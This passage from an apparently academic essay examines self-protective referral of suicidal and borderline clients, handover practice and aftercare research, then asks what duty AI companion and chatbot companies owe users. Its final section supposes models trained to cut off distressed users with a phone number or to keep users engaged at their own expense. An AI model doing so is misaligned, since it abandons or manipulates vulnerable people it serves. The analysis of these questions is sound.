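Professionals' reports of their own practice are more reassuring. Roush and colleagues (2018), in *Mental Health Professionals' Suicide Risk Assessment and Management Practices* (*Crisis*), asked 289 professionals to select from a list all the ways they respond to a new patient who is actively thinking about suicide but has made no attempt. Only 7.6% said they immediately refer such a patient to an emergency room, 3.8% to an inpatient unit, and 3.5% to a state-licensed mental health agency, so fewer than 15% chose any of these referrals. By contrast, 77.2% said they assess the risk and adjust their treatment, for example by seeing the patient more often.

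This is good evidence against the idea that most therapists drop a client at the first mention of suicide. It is weaker evidence about referrals like Dana's, because the list had no option for giving the patient the names of other therapists. The closest option was the state-licensed agency, and a therapist in private practice who hands out a list of colleagues might not have ticked it.

Only 44.3% ticked the statement that they continue to see the patient, depending on the quality of the relationship. The other 55.7% don't necessarily stop. Some may have thought it obvious that they would continue, and others may have disliked the condition. Many of them must also have ticked the option about adjusting treatment, which is hard to do without seeing the patient. But making continuation depend on the relationship leaves room for a therapist to stop seeing someone she doesn't like.

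The survey is more consistent with the vignette studies than it first appears. Professionals who read about Ronen were still moderately willing to treat him after a suicide attempt. In both kinds of study, most professionals seem ready to help, but suicide risk makes some of them hesitate, and the average willingness does little for a client who meets one of those.

Roush and colleagues also found that respondents' comfort with suicidal patients predicted how well they managed them. Fear of a patient's suicide did not, though respondents feared it more than any other event on the list. This fits the fuller version of the avoidance cycle, in which fear harms care when the therapist also doubts she can cope, better than the simple version, in which more fear means worse care. The survey was taken at a single point in time, though, so good practice may have made respondents comfortable, rather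 than comfort improving their practice. Nearly a third of respondents did not routinely ask every new patient about suicide, and their answers about how they respond to suicidal patients leave out the patients they never identified.

### Clients with a borderline diagnosis

Clinicians also avoid people with borderline personality disorder, a condition marked by unstable moods and relationships, impulsiveness and, often, self-harm. Black and colleagues (2011), in *Attitudes Toward Borderline Personality Disorder*, surveyed 706 clinicians at nine American academic centres, and nearly half said they preferred to avoid these patients. Clinicians who had worked with more of them in the past year were more caring and more hopeful about treatment. We would expect this from the avoidance cycle, because contact gives clinicians a chance to find that their fears were exaggerated. But clinicians who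 like the work also tend to do more of it, which could also explain the result.

Later studies have found the same dislike without measuring avoidance so directly. Chartonas, Kyratsous and colleagues (2017), in *Personality disorder*, sent British trainee psychiatrists a vignette of a patient with either borderline personality disorder or depression. The 76 who replied were more negative about the patient with the personality disorder, as psychiatrists had been in a similar study in 1988. Ukwuoma, Ajulu and colleagues, in *Psychiatric providers’ attitudes toward patients with borderline personality disorder* (2024), surveyed 139 staff on American psychiatric wards and found that nurses and doctors felt less warmly towards these patients than psychologists, social workers and other staff. At one hospital nobody returned any of 40 questionnaires, and the researchers later got a 44% response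 by offering a five-dollar voucher. The researchers did not ask whether staff avoid these patients or refer them elsewhere.

In *Does 'Difficult Patient' Status Contribute to De Facto Demedicalization?*, Sulzer (2015) drew on 22 in-depth interviews with American clinicians and concluded that clinicians routinely label people with borderline personality disorder "difficult" and then route them out of care, directly or indirectly. Twenty-two interviews can't show how common this is, but they do suggest that clinicians act on the preference Black and colleagues measured. The reluctance extends to antisocial personality disorder. *Antisocial personality disorder and therapeutic pessimism* describes a study of 130 clinicians in which about 60% of those in ordinary mental health services were not motivated to treat people with the disorder.

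About 70% of clients with borderline personality disorder attempt suicide at some point, and *Review of Contemporary Risk Management Challenges in the Treatment of Patients* suggests that fear of liability may therefore lead some clinicians to avoid them, though it presents this as a reasonable inference and not a finding. It also cites a survey of psychiatric training directors in which only about half of those who replied said their programme taught anything about diagnosing and treating the disorder. *Telehealth and Collaboratively Delivered Dialectical Behaviour Therapy* attributes some of the reluctance to clinicians' belief that they lack the skill and confidence to help.

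These clients stand to lose more than most from a self-protective referral. Desperate efforts to avoid abandonment are one of the diagnostic signs of the disorder, so a therapist who sends such a client away does what the client most dreads. The specialist may not take the client either. Krishnan, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) write in *Reasons Why Patients Are Turned Down From Treatment* that specialist personality disorder services in Britain frequently decline people after assessing them. In their series of 50 patients, the most common reason was poor engagement or motivation, which included missing appointments. A client whose last therapist has just given up on them may well miss appointments, and so risk being declined.

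### What practitioners are up against

Many practitioners who refer suicidal or difficult clients really haven't learned what to do, and aren't just making excuses. In a survey of more than 20,000 health workers responsible for delivering treatment, reported by Grumet and Jobes (2024) in *Zero Suicide What About Treat*, fewer than half said they had trained in a treatment designed for suicidal patients. Only 32.8% strongly agreed that they were confident they could provide one. Grumet and Jobes blame graduate programmes and professional certification, which rarely cover these treatments. Counsellors can hardly be expected to have a skill that their degree, licensing board and employer didn't teach them.

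Practitioners are also tired. About 36% of American psychologists said they felt burned out in 2023, according to the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy. A therapist who has slept badly for a month and already has four clients in crisis may be right to think she would give a fifth client poor care. Referring that client to someone else would protect her and might also protect the client.

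Some practitioners have already lost a client to suicide. Siebert, Schnell and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of patients suicide on the mental health of psychotherapists*, surveyed 117 German therapists who had lost a patient this way, on average about six years earlier. On a scale from 0 to 6, the therapists rated their shock at the time at 4.98 and their grief at 4.69. One wrote that the patient was known to be at high risk, but that losing him during intensive treatment, when they had a good relationship, "was terrible". In nearly a third of cases, the therapist had no supervision afterwards.

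The therapists also said they had become more alert to signs of suicide risk since the death (an average rating of 4.25, where 3 is neutral), which may make them better at their work. On average, they barely agreed that they felt more anxious when assessing suicidal patients (3.34) or classed more patients as high-risk (3.43), but the answers varied a great deal. For those who agreed strongly, one death could set off the avoidance cycle, since they would see danger in more clients and find it harder to bear.

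The researchers estimate that only about 5% of eligible therapists responded, and those with strong memories may have been more willing to take part. Few respondents were clinically ill. Still, a practitioner who fears a client's suicide has real reason for that fear, and telling her that lawsuits are rare addresses only part of it.

### A referral that protects only the counsellor

An example with invented numbers shows how a referral can make the practitioner safer and the client less safe. Suppose a client called Martin tells his counsellor that he has suicidal thoughts. If she keeps seeing him and gets weekly supervision, his chance of attempting suicide in the next six months is 4%. With a specialist it would be 3%, and with no help it would be 10%.

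The counsellor gives Martin a list of specialists. People often don't follow up on a list, so suppose he has an even chance of reaching a specialist. His risk is then 6.5%, halfway between 3% and 10%. The counsellor was right that a specialist would treat him better than she could, but sending him to look for one raised his risk by more than half.

Suppose she expects a claim against her to follow one in ten attempts by current clients, but only one in fifty by former clients she referred. Referring the client then lowers her own chance of facing a claim from 0.4% to 0.13%.

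| What the counsellor does (invented figures) | Chance that Martin reaches a specialist | Martin's risk of an attempt | Counsellor's risk of a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps seeing him, with supervision | Not needed | 4% | 0.4% |
| Gives him a list | 50% | 6.5% | 0.13% |
| Stays until a specialist has taken over | 95% | 3.35% | 0.07% |

On these figures, referral helps Martin only if his chance of reaching a specialist is above about 86%. The option in the last row is better for both of them than the other two, so the counsellor's interests don't have to conflict with his. But it takes more work and more time with a client who frightens her, while the list brings her relief the same afternoon.

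The result depends on the counsellor's belief that referring Martin protects her. But she has already accepted him as a client, so a careless ending can itself lead to an abandonment claim. If one attempt in ten also led to a claim when she gave him the list, her risk would rise to 0.65%, and she would have harmed them both. Christopher Martell, a psychologist interviewed by the Society of Clinical Psychology, similarly thinks that therapists who avoid asking about suicide could increase their liability. But a frightened counsellor acts on the risk she perceives. If Martin never reaches anyone, she probably won't hear about it, so nothing corrects her impression that the referral went well.

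### A test for self-protective referral

A practitioner's anxiety alone doesn't show that a referral was self-protective. Becker-Haimes and colleagues point out that anxious avoidance is sometimes sensible, as when a therapist feels uneasy about delivering a demanding treatment to a patient who has just learned of a death in the family. Her unease is a sound response to the patient's situation, and she should change the plan. In their view, avoidance becomes a problem when the clinician's own feelings drive the decision instead of the patient's interests.

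One way to test whether a referral is self-protective is to imagine that the practitioner has no fear, dislike or legal risk of her own, while everything about the client stays the same, including how much the practitioner could help. If she would still make the referral at the same time and in the same way, the client's needs explain it and it is justified; otherwise, it was self-protective.

The words "at this time and in this way" matter because a practitioner may have a good reason to refer a client but a bad reason for when or how they do it. Martin's counsellor could pass the test on whether to refer him and still fail it for doing so tonight with a photocopied list.

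Nobody can directly observe whether a practitioner is referring for the client's sake or her own, and she may not know herself, so her conduct is the best evidence. Knapp recommends that therapists with high-risk patients involve the patient in decisions, consult colleagues, monitor the patient's risk and progress, and keep adequate records. A practitioner who is referring for the client's sake has good reason to do the first three, while one who wants to escape has a reason to skip them, because they prolong her contact with the problem. Consultation is probably the strongest evidence, since a colleague may supply the skill she lacks, and she then needs another reason to refer. Records are the weakest, because a practitioner who is thinking mainly about a lawsuit may keep excellent ones.

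A referral can also be premature without being self-protective. A newly qualified counsellor who has heard that only specialists may treat suicidal clients might calmly refer one at once, without consulting anybody. She has misunderstood her job, and a supervisor could quickly correct her.

The test is hard to apply to therapists whose own condition makes them worse at helping. Burnout seems to belong on the client's side of the comparison, because an exhausted therapist has less to give. But a terrified therapist may also be unable to listen, and if her terror counts as a fact about the care available, every frightened practitioner passes the test. The solution is to judge her ability to help after she has tried ordinary remedies, such as supervision, a lighter caseload or training. If she still can't help the client, he is better off with someone else. Until she has tried these remedies,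 she doesn't know what help she could give, so unwillingness to help is easily mistaken for inability.

Some self-protective referrals are also permissible. If a client threatens to kill his therapist, the ethics codes allow her to stop treating him to protect herself, even though she would have continued without the threat. The test correctly identifies her motive, but it doesn't show that she acted wrongly. It therefore works best when a practitioner claims to be referring a client for the client's own good.

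### Dana's referral

Dana's counsellor made that claim by telling her that she needed a specialist. It may well have been true, since it is quite common for counsellors to have no training in treating suicidal clients, according to Grumet and Jobes's figures.

But suppose Dana had ended the eighth session by admitting to a serious gambling problem, which the counsellor was equally unprepared to treat. The counsellor would very probably have booked a ninth session and spent the week finding out who treats gambling. A wish to get away from Dana's danger explains well why the work had to stop that evening, which a lack of training does not.

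The urgency of Dana's suicidal thoughts would be a reason to telephone a specialist or a crisis service while she was still in the room, and to speak to her again the next day. The counsellor could say that suicidal thoughts are more urgent than gambling and that the quick referral was for Dana's sake, but urgency is a poor reason to leave her to make five calls by herself. The counsellor did none of the things Knapp recommends that would have kept the two of them in contact.

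The referral was certainly premature, because Dana spoke at the end of the session and the counsellor sent her away before consulting anyone. It was probably also self-protective, though the counsellor may have sincerely believed that an untrained person should say nothing more to a suicidal client. But a counsellor who believed that would have badly wanted to know whether Dana reached someone trained, and could have found out with one phone call the next morning.

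## How a client is handed over, and what happens afterwards

A sound transfer ends with a phone call like the one Dana's counsellor could have made the next morning. The professional codes contain little guidance on how to carry out a transfer, so the steps below come mostly from clinical writing and research on endings.

1. The counsellor raises the ending early. Barnett recommends telling clients at the outset about anything that could cut the work short, such as an insurer's limit on sessions or the date a trainee leaves.
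2. She explains honestly why someone else should take over, and leaves time for the client to be upset about it.
3. They agree on what the client needs next. The client may know something that rules a clinic out, such as an ex-husband who works there.
4. She finds a practitioner who can treat the problem, has a place and accepts the client, and she gets a date for the first appointment.
5. If the client consents, she passes on the records or a short summary, so that the client doesn't have to start her story again.
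6. She keeps seeing the client, or at least stays within reach, until that appointment.
7. She checks that the client went, and helps again if not.

A counsellor who gives a client a list of names leaves the fourth step to the client and usually skips the last three. Dana's counsellor also largely skipped the first three.

Research gives little guidance on how long all this should take. Rabinowitz, Yim and Muran (2025), in *Termination of psychotherapy*, reviewed 67 studies of endings and found only two that measured the share of therapy spent on the ending. In one, the share was about 8% for planned endings, and in the other it was about 17%. In a twelve-session therapy that means one or two sessions, but neither figure shows how much time is enough.

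Staying until the first appointment can be a lot to ask. If the specialist's waiting list is four months long, the counsellor has four more months with a client whose main problem she can't treat. But she can still see the client every fortnight, keep a safety plan up to date and get supervision, which is much better than leaving the client without support until the appointment.

### Christine's tenth session

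*When Unchecked Biases Lead to Imposition of Values* (Myers, Morse and Wheeler, 2015) discusses an invented case in which the counsellor gets almost every step wrong. Christine, a Protestant, is engaged to Jeremy, whose Orthodox Jewish parents oppose the marriage. She asks a private practice for a Jewish counsellor to advise her on dealing with them, and the practice assigns her to Steve. Before they meet, an insurance clerk tells Steve that Christine's policy covers ten sessions.

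Steve privately sides with the parents and tries to talk Christine out of the engagement. His supervisor, Marvin, warns him against imposing his values. When Marvin later asks how the sessions are going, Steve says she is still defensive, and Marvin doesn't ask further.

At the tenth session Steve tells Christine bluntly that she shouldn't marry Jeremy. She wants to continue counselling but can't afford the fees. He thinks more sessions would be no use to her, but says he is stopping because her cover has run out. He adds that she "might try" a community mental health centre that charges according to income. She complains to the state licensing board.

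Myers and colleagues write as a panel advising on the complaint. They find that Steve imposed his values and ended the work improperly, and say he could have warned Christine by the seventh or eighth week that her problem might outlast her cover. They also fault the referral, because counsellors around Atlanta customarily give two or three and Steve did not name a specific centre. The panel recommends a reprimand, at least 30 hours of supervision over a year, further training, and probation until he has finished the supervision and training. It concludes, on an outside expert's advice, that he probably broke no Georgia law.

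The criticism of Steve's timing is right but mild, since he knew about the limit before he met Christine. He could have told her at the first session, and they could have decided together how to use the ten sessions. The point about the number of referrals is less convincing. Referring her to three private counsellors would have followed local custom, but it wouldn't have helped her because she couldn't pay. She needed one low-fee centre with a vacancy and a start date, and with a few weeks' notice Steve could probably have found one in an afternoon.

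Steve's dishonesty about the reason also harmed Christine. If he had admitted by the fifth session that he thought the work was going nowhere, she could have replied that the problem was his counselling and asked for someone else while she still had half her cover left.

The panel also holds that Steve abandoned Christine. She was certainly treated badly, but whether she was abandoned is debatable, because the ACA's 2026 draft would make risk to the client part of the definition, and nothing in the case suggests that she was at risk.

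### How many people reach the next service

Some of the clearest figures on whether people take up a referral come from patients leaving hospital after a suicide attempt. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Community Aftercare Linkage and Acute Clinical Outcomes Among Patients*, studied 975 such patients from one emergency department in Seoul. The hospital offered them case management, in which staff contacted them four to six times to check on them and arrange a referral to a community mental health centre. Of the 975, 530 (54.4%) accepted the offer and 213 (21.8%) registered at a centre, which is only about 40% of those who accepted. The researchers could count registrations because the centres faxed the results back to the hospital.

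The share who got some care was probably higher, because people who never registered may have gone to a psychiatrist they already had. But registering is only a first step, and Kim and colleagues did not measure how many stayed in treatment. Staff attributed 43% of the 445 refusals of case management to psychological burden and 35% to physical or practical obstacles. In the remaining cases, they reported that the person saw no need for it or had little insight into their condition.

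Other reported attendance rates are higher, but many people still go without care. Homan, Marciniak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt*, cite research in which 35% of patients attended a follow-up appointment within a week of leaving hospital, and 55% within a month. *Development and Implementation of Postdischarge Text Messages to Adolescents With Suicidal Thoughts* cites research in which 42% of adolescents who had attempted suicide missed their first appointment and 25% never attended one.

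A fast service can do much better. *Evaluation of a brief intervention within a stepped care whole of service* describes a clinic that offered three sessions to people with personality disorder. Over seven years it received 191 referrals, and the median wait for a first appointment was three days, with a maximum of 45. About 84% attended at least once, and 42% completed all three sessions. The short wait probably helped, but nearly all the referrals with a recorded source came from the mental health service's own crisis team, and these clients did not have to search for a practitioner they did not know who had a vacancy.

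Given these figures, Martin's hypothetical 50% chance of reaching a specialist seems about right, or even generous. Many of the people counted had an appointment or a case manager, while he had only a list. Even the three-day clinic's rate was just below 86%, the level above which a referral would have helped him. The comparison is loose, because a client in private counselling may be less ill than someone leaving hospital and better able to make phone calls.

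### When the therapist changes

Clients who do arrive at the next service have still lost their first therapist. Steuwe, Berg and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of therapist change after initial contact and traumatic burden on dropout*, studied 89 inpatients at a German clinic, most of them with borderline personality disorder. Each had a one-hour briefing with a therapist and usually began treatment two or three months later. The clinic tried to keep the same therapist for both, but often couldn't for organisational reasons. Of the 47 patients who got a different therapist, 40.4% dropped out of treatment, compared with 7.1% of the 42 who kept the same one.

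That is a surprisingly large difference, given that patients had spent only an hour with the first therapist. In a model that allowed for several patients sharing a therapist, patients whose therapist changed had 4.59 times the odds of dropping out. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from 2.19 to 9.59. The clinic never changed a therapist for clinical reasons, so therapists weren't passing on patients they disliked. This makes the result better evidence than a simple comparison of referred and unreferred clients.

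It is still one small study, and the lower figure rests on three patients. No patient gave the change as a reason for leaving, and in half of the 22 dropouts the ward discharged the patient, usually for breaking rules. Perhaps patients who had lost their first therapist were less willing to tolerate the rules. The effect may also be much weaker in clients who fear abandonment less.

According to Rabinowitz and colleagues, transfers go best when the departing therapist is warm, takes responsibility and keeps good notes, and when the new one can tolerate the client's anger about the change. A meeting between the two therapists helps, and patients may become more anxious without one. Trainee psychiatrists often put off telling patients that they are leaving. They feel guilty, anxious or sad about leaving, and occasionally relieved.

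A departing therapist can also hold on to a client for too long. Marmarosh's *Fostering Engagement During Termination* gives a fictionalised example of a therapist about to move to another state. In the last session, the therapist says they may be able to work together again in a year and gives the client a mobile number. The client cheers up at once and says she can rely on the new therapist "until you are back in town". The offer spares them both a painful goodbye, but it makes the new therapist a stopgap even before the first appointment. A therapist who stays until the new practitioner takes over should therefore set a clear end to their own involvement.

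### Warm handoffs

In a warm handoff, the first practitioner contacts the next one and stays with the client until contact is made. In American primary care, a doctor typically introduces the patient to a psychologist face to face during the same visit. *Examining the Utility of a Telehealth Warm Handoff in Integrated Primary Care* reports that most of the literature supports the practice as a way to engage patients in treatment. Clinicians also say it reduces stigma and builds trust, but their opinions are weaker evidence than attendance figures would be.

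Some attendance figures come from a related field, referrals for social needs such as childcare, fuel and housing. *Screening and Referral Care Delivery Services and Unmet Health-Related Social Needs*, a systematic review, compares direct referrals, in which staff make the connection, with indirect ones, in which they give out information. In one study, 41% of children connected with an education service after a direct referral, compared with 18% after an indirect one. For a development programme, 25% attended after a direct referral and 11% after an indirect one. In another study, the share of patients who connected rose from 5% to 75% after staff switched to direct referral, though such a large increase is probably due in part to how poorly the old system worked.

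The same review includes a null result from a study that added help from an on-site advocate to an ordinary indirect referral. Many more people connected with the advocate (32.8% against 4.4%), but only slightly more used the outside service (21.4% against 17.4%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Warm handoffs take time. In *Formative evaluation prior to implementation of a brief treatment*, a study of trauma care in primary care clinics, one clinician described "a kind of subtle disincentive", because each handoff takes up a room and another 10 or 15 minutes. A handoff is worth the time if it raises attendance by close to the margins above. A counsellor who works alone has no psychologist on site to introduce, but she could telephone the new practitioner with the client beside her.

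### Letters after discharge

Even a good transfer fails if the client refuses it. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention* (Motto and Bostrom, 2001) gives the full report of a trial that the psychiatrist Jerome Motto began in 1969 to test what could still be done for such people. Research staff interviewed 3,005 people admitted to nine San Francisco psychiatric facilities for depression or suicidality. A month after discharge, 843 of them had declined further treatment or already given it up. The researchers randomly assigned 454 of these people to receive no further contact and 389 to receive 24 short letters over five years from the person who had interviewed them in hospital. In a typical letter, the staff member asked for nothing, hoped that things were going well and said the staff would be glad to hear back.

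After two years, about 1.7% of the people who got letters had killed themselves, against 3.6% of those who didn't, or roughly one fewer death for every 50 people sent letters. The difference was barely statistically significant on a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction, and would have missed the usual threshold on a two-sided test. Over five years the difference was no longer significant, and by the fourteenth year it had disappeared.

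About a quarter of the people who received the letters wrote back warmly. One had thought that "when a patient left the hospital your concern ended there". Eleven asked for the letters to stop. Some recipients, or their families, later asked the staff for help getting back into treatment.

Later researchers have tested similar contacts on many more people, with less striking results. *Caring contacts for suicide prevention* (Skopp, Smolenski and colleagues) pooled six trials. *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans* (Reger, Legler and colleagues, 2024) evaluated letters to American veterans who had called a crisis line. Homan and colleagues covered a wider range of brief help, including short courses of therapy and telephone calls. In the table, a ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common among people who got the contact, and the brackets show 95% confidence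 intervals.

| Study | People | Suicides or attempts | Reaching care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motto and Bostrom | 843 former inpatients who had refused or stopped treatment | Suicides 1.7% against 3.6% at two years; 3.9% against 4.6% at five | Not measured |
| Skopp and colleagues | 6,218 in six trials | Fewer attempts at one year; effect on deaths uncertain | Not measured |
| Reger and colleagues | 87,926 veterans sent letters, compared mostly with earlier callers | Attempts: hazard ratio 1.02 (0.95 to 1.09) | Outpatient mental health care: hazard ratio 1.19 (1.17 to 1.22) |
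| Homan and colleagues | 9,552 in 36 trials | Repeat attempts: odds ratio 0.72 (0.54 to 0.95) | Odds ratio 2.25 (0.71 to 7.17), so no reliable effect |

The veterans' study is the largest and the most discouraging on suicide attempts. But Reger and colleagues randomised only whether a clinician or a fellow veteran signed the letters, which made no difference. Their comparison group, who received no letters, was largely people who had called before the programme began in June 2020, so the pandemic confounds the comparison. The finding on care also depends on statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, 70.9% of recipients had any outpatient mental health care over the next year, against 75.1% of non-recipients, though recipients were also less likely to have been using it beforehand.

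Homan and colleagues' result on repeat attempts is encouraging but fragile. When they corrected for small studies that may have gone unpublished, the odds ratio moved to 0.84 and was no longer significant, although they doubted that the correction works well on such varied trials. More intensive contact may have a larger effect. *Active contact and follow-up interventions to prevent repeat suicide attempts* pooled two trials with 984 emergency patients and found about half the risk of another attempt within six months (risk ratio 0.48). In one of them, case managers stayed in touch after discharge, encouraged patients to continue treatment and coordinated their care.

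Motto's letters may have worked better because of who received them and who wrote them. *Brief interventions in suicide prevention across the continuum of care*, an editorial, suggests that such contact is most likely to help people like Motto's patients, who had been in hospital and refused further treatment. Motto's patients also heard from someone who had spent two to four hours listening to them, while the veterans heard from a stranger. If that difference matters, a counsellor who has known a client for eight sessions is well placed to write such letters.

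### Why outcomes after referral are hard to compare

Simply comparing clients a counsellor refers with those she keeps can't show whether referral leaves clients worse off, because the two groups may have differed from the start. In Motto and Bostrom's study, 6.2% of the 1,939 people who accepted treatment after leaving hospital killed themselves within five years, compared with 4.6% of those who refused it and got no letters. The researchers suggest that the people who accepted treatment were probably more ill, so the higher rate doesn't show that treatment was dangerous.

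Counsellors tend to refer the clients who worry them most, so clients who do badly after a referral might have done just as badly with the first counsellor. Studying only the people who reach the next service can bias the results the other way. In Kim and colleagues' study, people who had been to college had 1.69 times the odds of registering, and people who are good at finding their way through a health system may well have other advantages.

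A trial could avoid this problem by randomly giving clients either a list of names or an arranged transfer, then recording how many reach a first appointment and how they are doing six months later. Practitioners already do both, so the comparison would be hard to object to for clients who are not in danger.

### Three ways a client can be hurt

A handover can harm a client because she loses a particular person, because she goes without care, or because of the way the practitioner handles it. These harms often occur together, but they need different remedies.

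Steuwe and colleagues' study comes closest to isolating the effect of losing a therapist, because the patients kept their place in treatment and the clinic had warned them that the therapist might change. If the change caused the extra dropouts, those patients left because they lost someone they had met once. Among clients generally, Rabinowitz and colleagues report more positive than negative feelings at the end of therapy, but also that sorrow and self-doubt are common whoever decides to stop.

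Repeated losses seem to be worse. In *Experiences of service transitions in Australian early intervention psychosis services*, almost half of the young people and supporters interviewed talked about staff turnover, and one supporter had counted more than ten care coordinators in three years. A young person described feeling "passed around". In a comment on Barnett's article on ethical endings, a reader wrote that ten therapists in a row had left him in 16 years at a New York clinic staffed largely by trainees. Each of those endings could have been proper, but he called the experience being "serially deserted" and blamed the clinic's design more than any one therapist.

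Going without care is a different harm, and the client may not feel it. One of Marmarosh's fictionalised clients says cheerfully that when it's time to end, it's time to move on. If a client like that never calls the next therapist, he goes untreated even though his feelings aren't hurt. Even after a kind last session, he needs a place, a date and someone to check that he went.

Clients seem to resent the manner of an ending most. Endings initiated by the therapist bring more hurt and anger than others, according to Rabinowitz and colleagues. Clients whose therapists stop replying feel frustrated, anxious and resentful. They often look for the cause in their own behaviour, even though they blame the therapist, and the feelings fade with time. The review found little research on this. It also excluded studies limited to particular groups, such as people with borderline personality disorder,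 so it has the least evidence on the clients likely to take an ending hardest.

A client can still feel hurt when the therapist does everything correctly. Another of Marmarosh's clients has had referrals and praise for her good work, but still suspects that the therapist wants to be rid of her and is using the twelve-session limit as an excuse. Hearing about the limit at the first session would at least make it harder for her to believe the therapist invented it at the end.

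An arranged transfer can prevent a gap in care, and honesty and notice can make the ending much less painful, but the client still loses the person she confided in. A counsellor who could safely keep a client with some supervision should weigh that loss before deciding to refer, even when the next practitioner is excellent and available soon.

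## Who would owe an AI user a duty of non-abandonment

Suppose Dana had never seen a counsellor and had spent those eight weeks typing to an AI system every evening. It might have been an AI companion used for a continuing emotional or social relationship, a chatbot sold as therapy, or an AI adviser, such as a general chatbot that she first consulted about the divorce. If the help stopped after she mentioned suicide, she could complain of abandonment only if somebody had owed her a duty. A counsellor's duty rests on what the counsellor undertook, what the client disclosed, how far the client depends on the counsellor, and whether the client has anyone else to turn to.

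### What the company has undertaken

A counsellor takes a client on, and both of them know it. Dana becomes an AI user by downloading an app and accepting the terms of service, without anyone at the company taking her on as a client.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that a company implicitly undertakes to act in its users' interest when it builds a system that comes across as attentive, constant and concerned, even if its terms of service deny this. For the stronger party in a relationship to be a fiduciary, it must have undertaken, openly or by implication, to act in the other's interest, and the other must reasonably rely on that. Power alone is not enough, since employers have power over their staff without being their fiduciaries.

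Makers of AI companions often explicitly promise care. Replika's slogan was "The AI companion who cares" when De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested the app for *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. A company that sells a chatbot as therapy comes even closer to promising what a counsellor does, because it offers help with a problem as well as companionship.

General chatbots are the hard case. Lange judges the strength of an undertaking by what the company built the system for, how much it invites users to disclose and personalise, and how long it intends them to use it. He thinks a general assistant meets all three conditions once someone has used it for months and given it custom instructions and a personal history. That conclusion seems hasty, because months of use show how much Dana relies on the chatbot but don't change what the company set out to offer her, just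 as a barman doesn't become a regular's therapist by hearing his troubles every night.

In an earlier paper, *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, Lange (2026) argues more cautiously that a company takes on a weaker form of the obligation if it can foresee that people will use a general chatbot as a companion and does nothing to redirect them. Companies can foresee this. Lange cites a report in which Anthropic described large-scale emotional use of a system "not designed for emotional support and connection".

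### What users confide, and whom else they have

A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). The youth organisation Young Life surveyed young people in 11 countries and found that more than a third had an AI companion. Most of those who did found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives (Crossmap News, 2026, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*).

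Some AI users confide serious problems. According to the newsletter Inflection Weekly, Ryan McBain and colleagues found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 used chatbots for mental-health advice in 2025, up from 13.1% the year before. Of those users, 63.3% had told nobody they were doing this. They may have told someone about the problem itself, but if the chatbot stopped helping, nobody around them would know.

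Disclosure counts about equally for all three kinds of system, because it depends on what Dana typed, not on what the company sells. She would have to tell a new counsellor her story again, but she could paste the conversation into another chatbot in a minute. Still, if the replies turned cold just after she mentioned suicide, she would have the same reason to keep quiet next time.

Surveys measure dependence less well. Young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led them to AI or AI had made them lonelier. In most countries, their most common rating of their AI companionship was medium. Among American adults who use the internet, 27% have significant emotional or social interactions with general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and a third of those, or about 9% of adults online, consider the chatbot a friend, according to Elon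 University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026). People who consider a chatbot a friend would not necessarily suffer without it, but even a small share of them would be a great many people.

A doctor's patient is usually ill before they meet. Lange points out that companies offering AI companions, by contrast, create much of their users' dependence themselves, through features such as lasting memory and gradually deepening intimacy, and profit from it. Goodin argued that responsibility grows with another person's vulnerability to one's choices. If so, it should grow further when one created the vulnerability. This argument applies best to AI companions, because most people who use a therapy chatbot had their troubles before they started using it.

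The lack of substitutes is the weakest ground for a duty of non-abandonment. About 93% of the young people in Gallup's survey had at least one strong in-person friendship, and someone who loses one chatbot can open another the same evening. A new chatbot is usually enough for ordinary advice, but it is less useful to someone attached to a particular character, or to someone in distress who can't judge whether it is any good. Some young people had no friendships of any kind, and they stood out for having no trusted adult outside the family. If a company withdraws help from one of them, that person may lose most of the support they have.

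Dana would therefore have the strongest claim against a company that sold her a companion or therapy. Her claim against the maker of a general chatbot would depend on how she had used it. The maker holds the record of that use, so it could hardly say it didn't know.

### Which company owes what

A friend who shows concern commits herself, and you can complain to her if she then ignores you. Lange argues that nobody in the conversation has made a commitment when an AI companion's reply expresses concern, because the company shaped the reply from outside and can change it tomorrow. He compares this to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano gives Christian the words that win Roxane. Even if Roxane knew this, she could not hold Christian answerable for words that were not his.

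A model is therefore a poor candidate for owing Dana any lasting duty. It can't control whether it will be running next week, and she can't get notice or compensation from it. But a company keeps or breaks its own duty through the model's conduct. The model's replies can stay useful after a frightening disclosure or become evasive, and they can contain promises the company doesn't intend to keep. The company is responsible for training and testing how the model replies, much as a clinic is responsible for the script it gives its receptionist.

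One company may train the model and another may run the product. Lange assigns duties according to control, so companies that share control also share the duties that come with it. The company that trains the model decides what the training rewards, so it owes users loyalty, which means it must not train the model to keep people talking at their own expense. The company that runs the product usually controls the character's personality and memory, the monitoring, and when the system intervenes. It owes users competent care and may change the product only for purposes that fit what they signed up for.

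By the same reasoning, the company that runs the product should give users notice and help them find an alternative, because it has their accounts and can contact them. It can only give notice if it knows about the change, so a company that retires a model should first warn the businesses that rely on it. No company owes this duty to a person who runs a companion on her own computer and controls its settings, since nobody else can change it or take it away.

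### How a company's position differs from a counsellor's

A model does not get tired or worry about its licence. It has no anxiety to relieve by referring Dana, and could reply to her with equal patience at any hour. Its company, however, does fear lawsuits and bad publicity, and can train the model to protect it from them. If it made the model cut short any conversation about distress and display a telephone number, that would be a self-protective referral by the company. As with counsellors, the test is whether the company would keep the rule if it faced neither risk.

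The company's choice also affects many more people than a counsellor's. Lange notes that a provider can revise millions of interactions with a single policy change. If a company with ten million users adopted a rule that wrongly cut off one user in a thousand (invented figures), 10,000 people would lose access at once. A client whose counsellor is too nervous to help might find another who will, but every user of the product is subject to the same rule.

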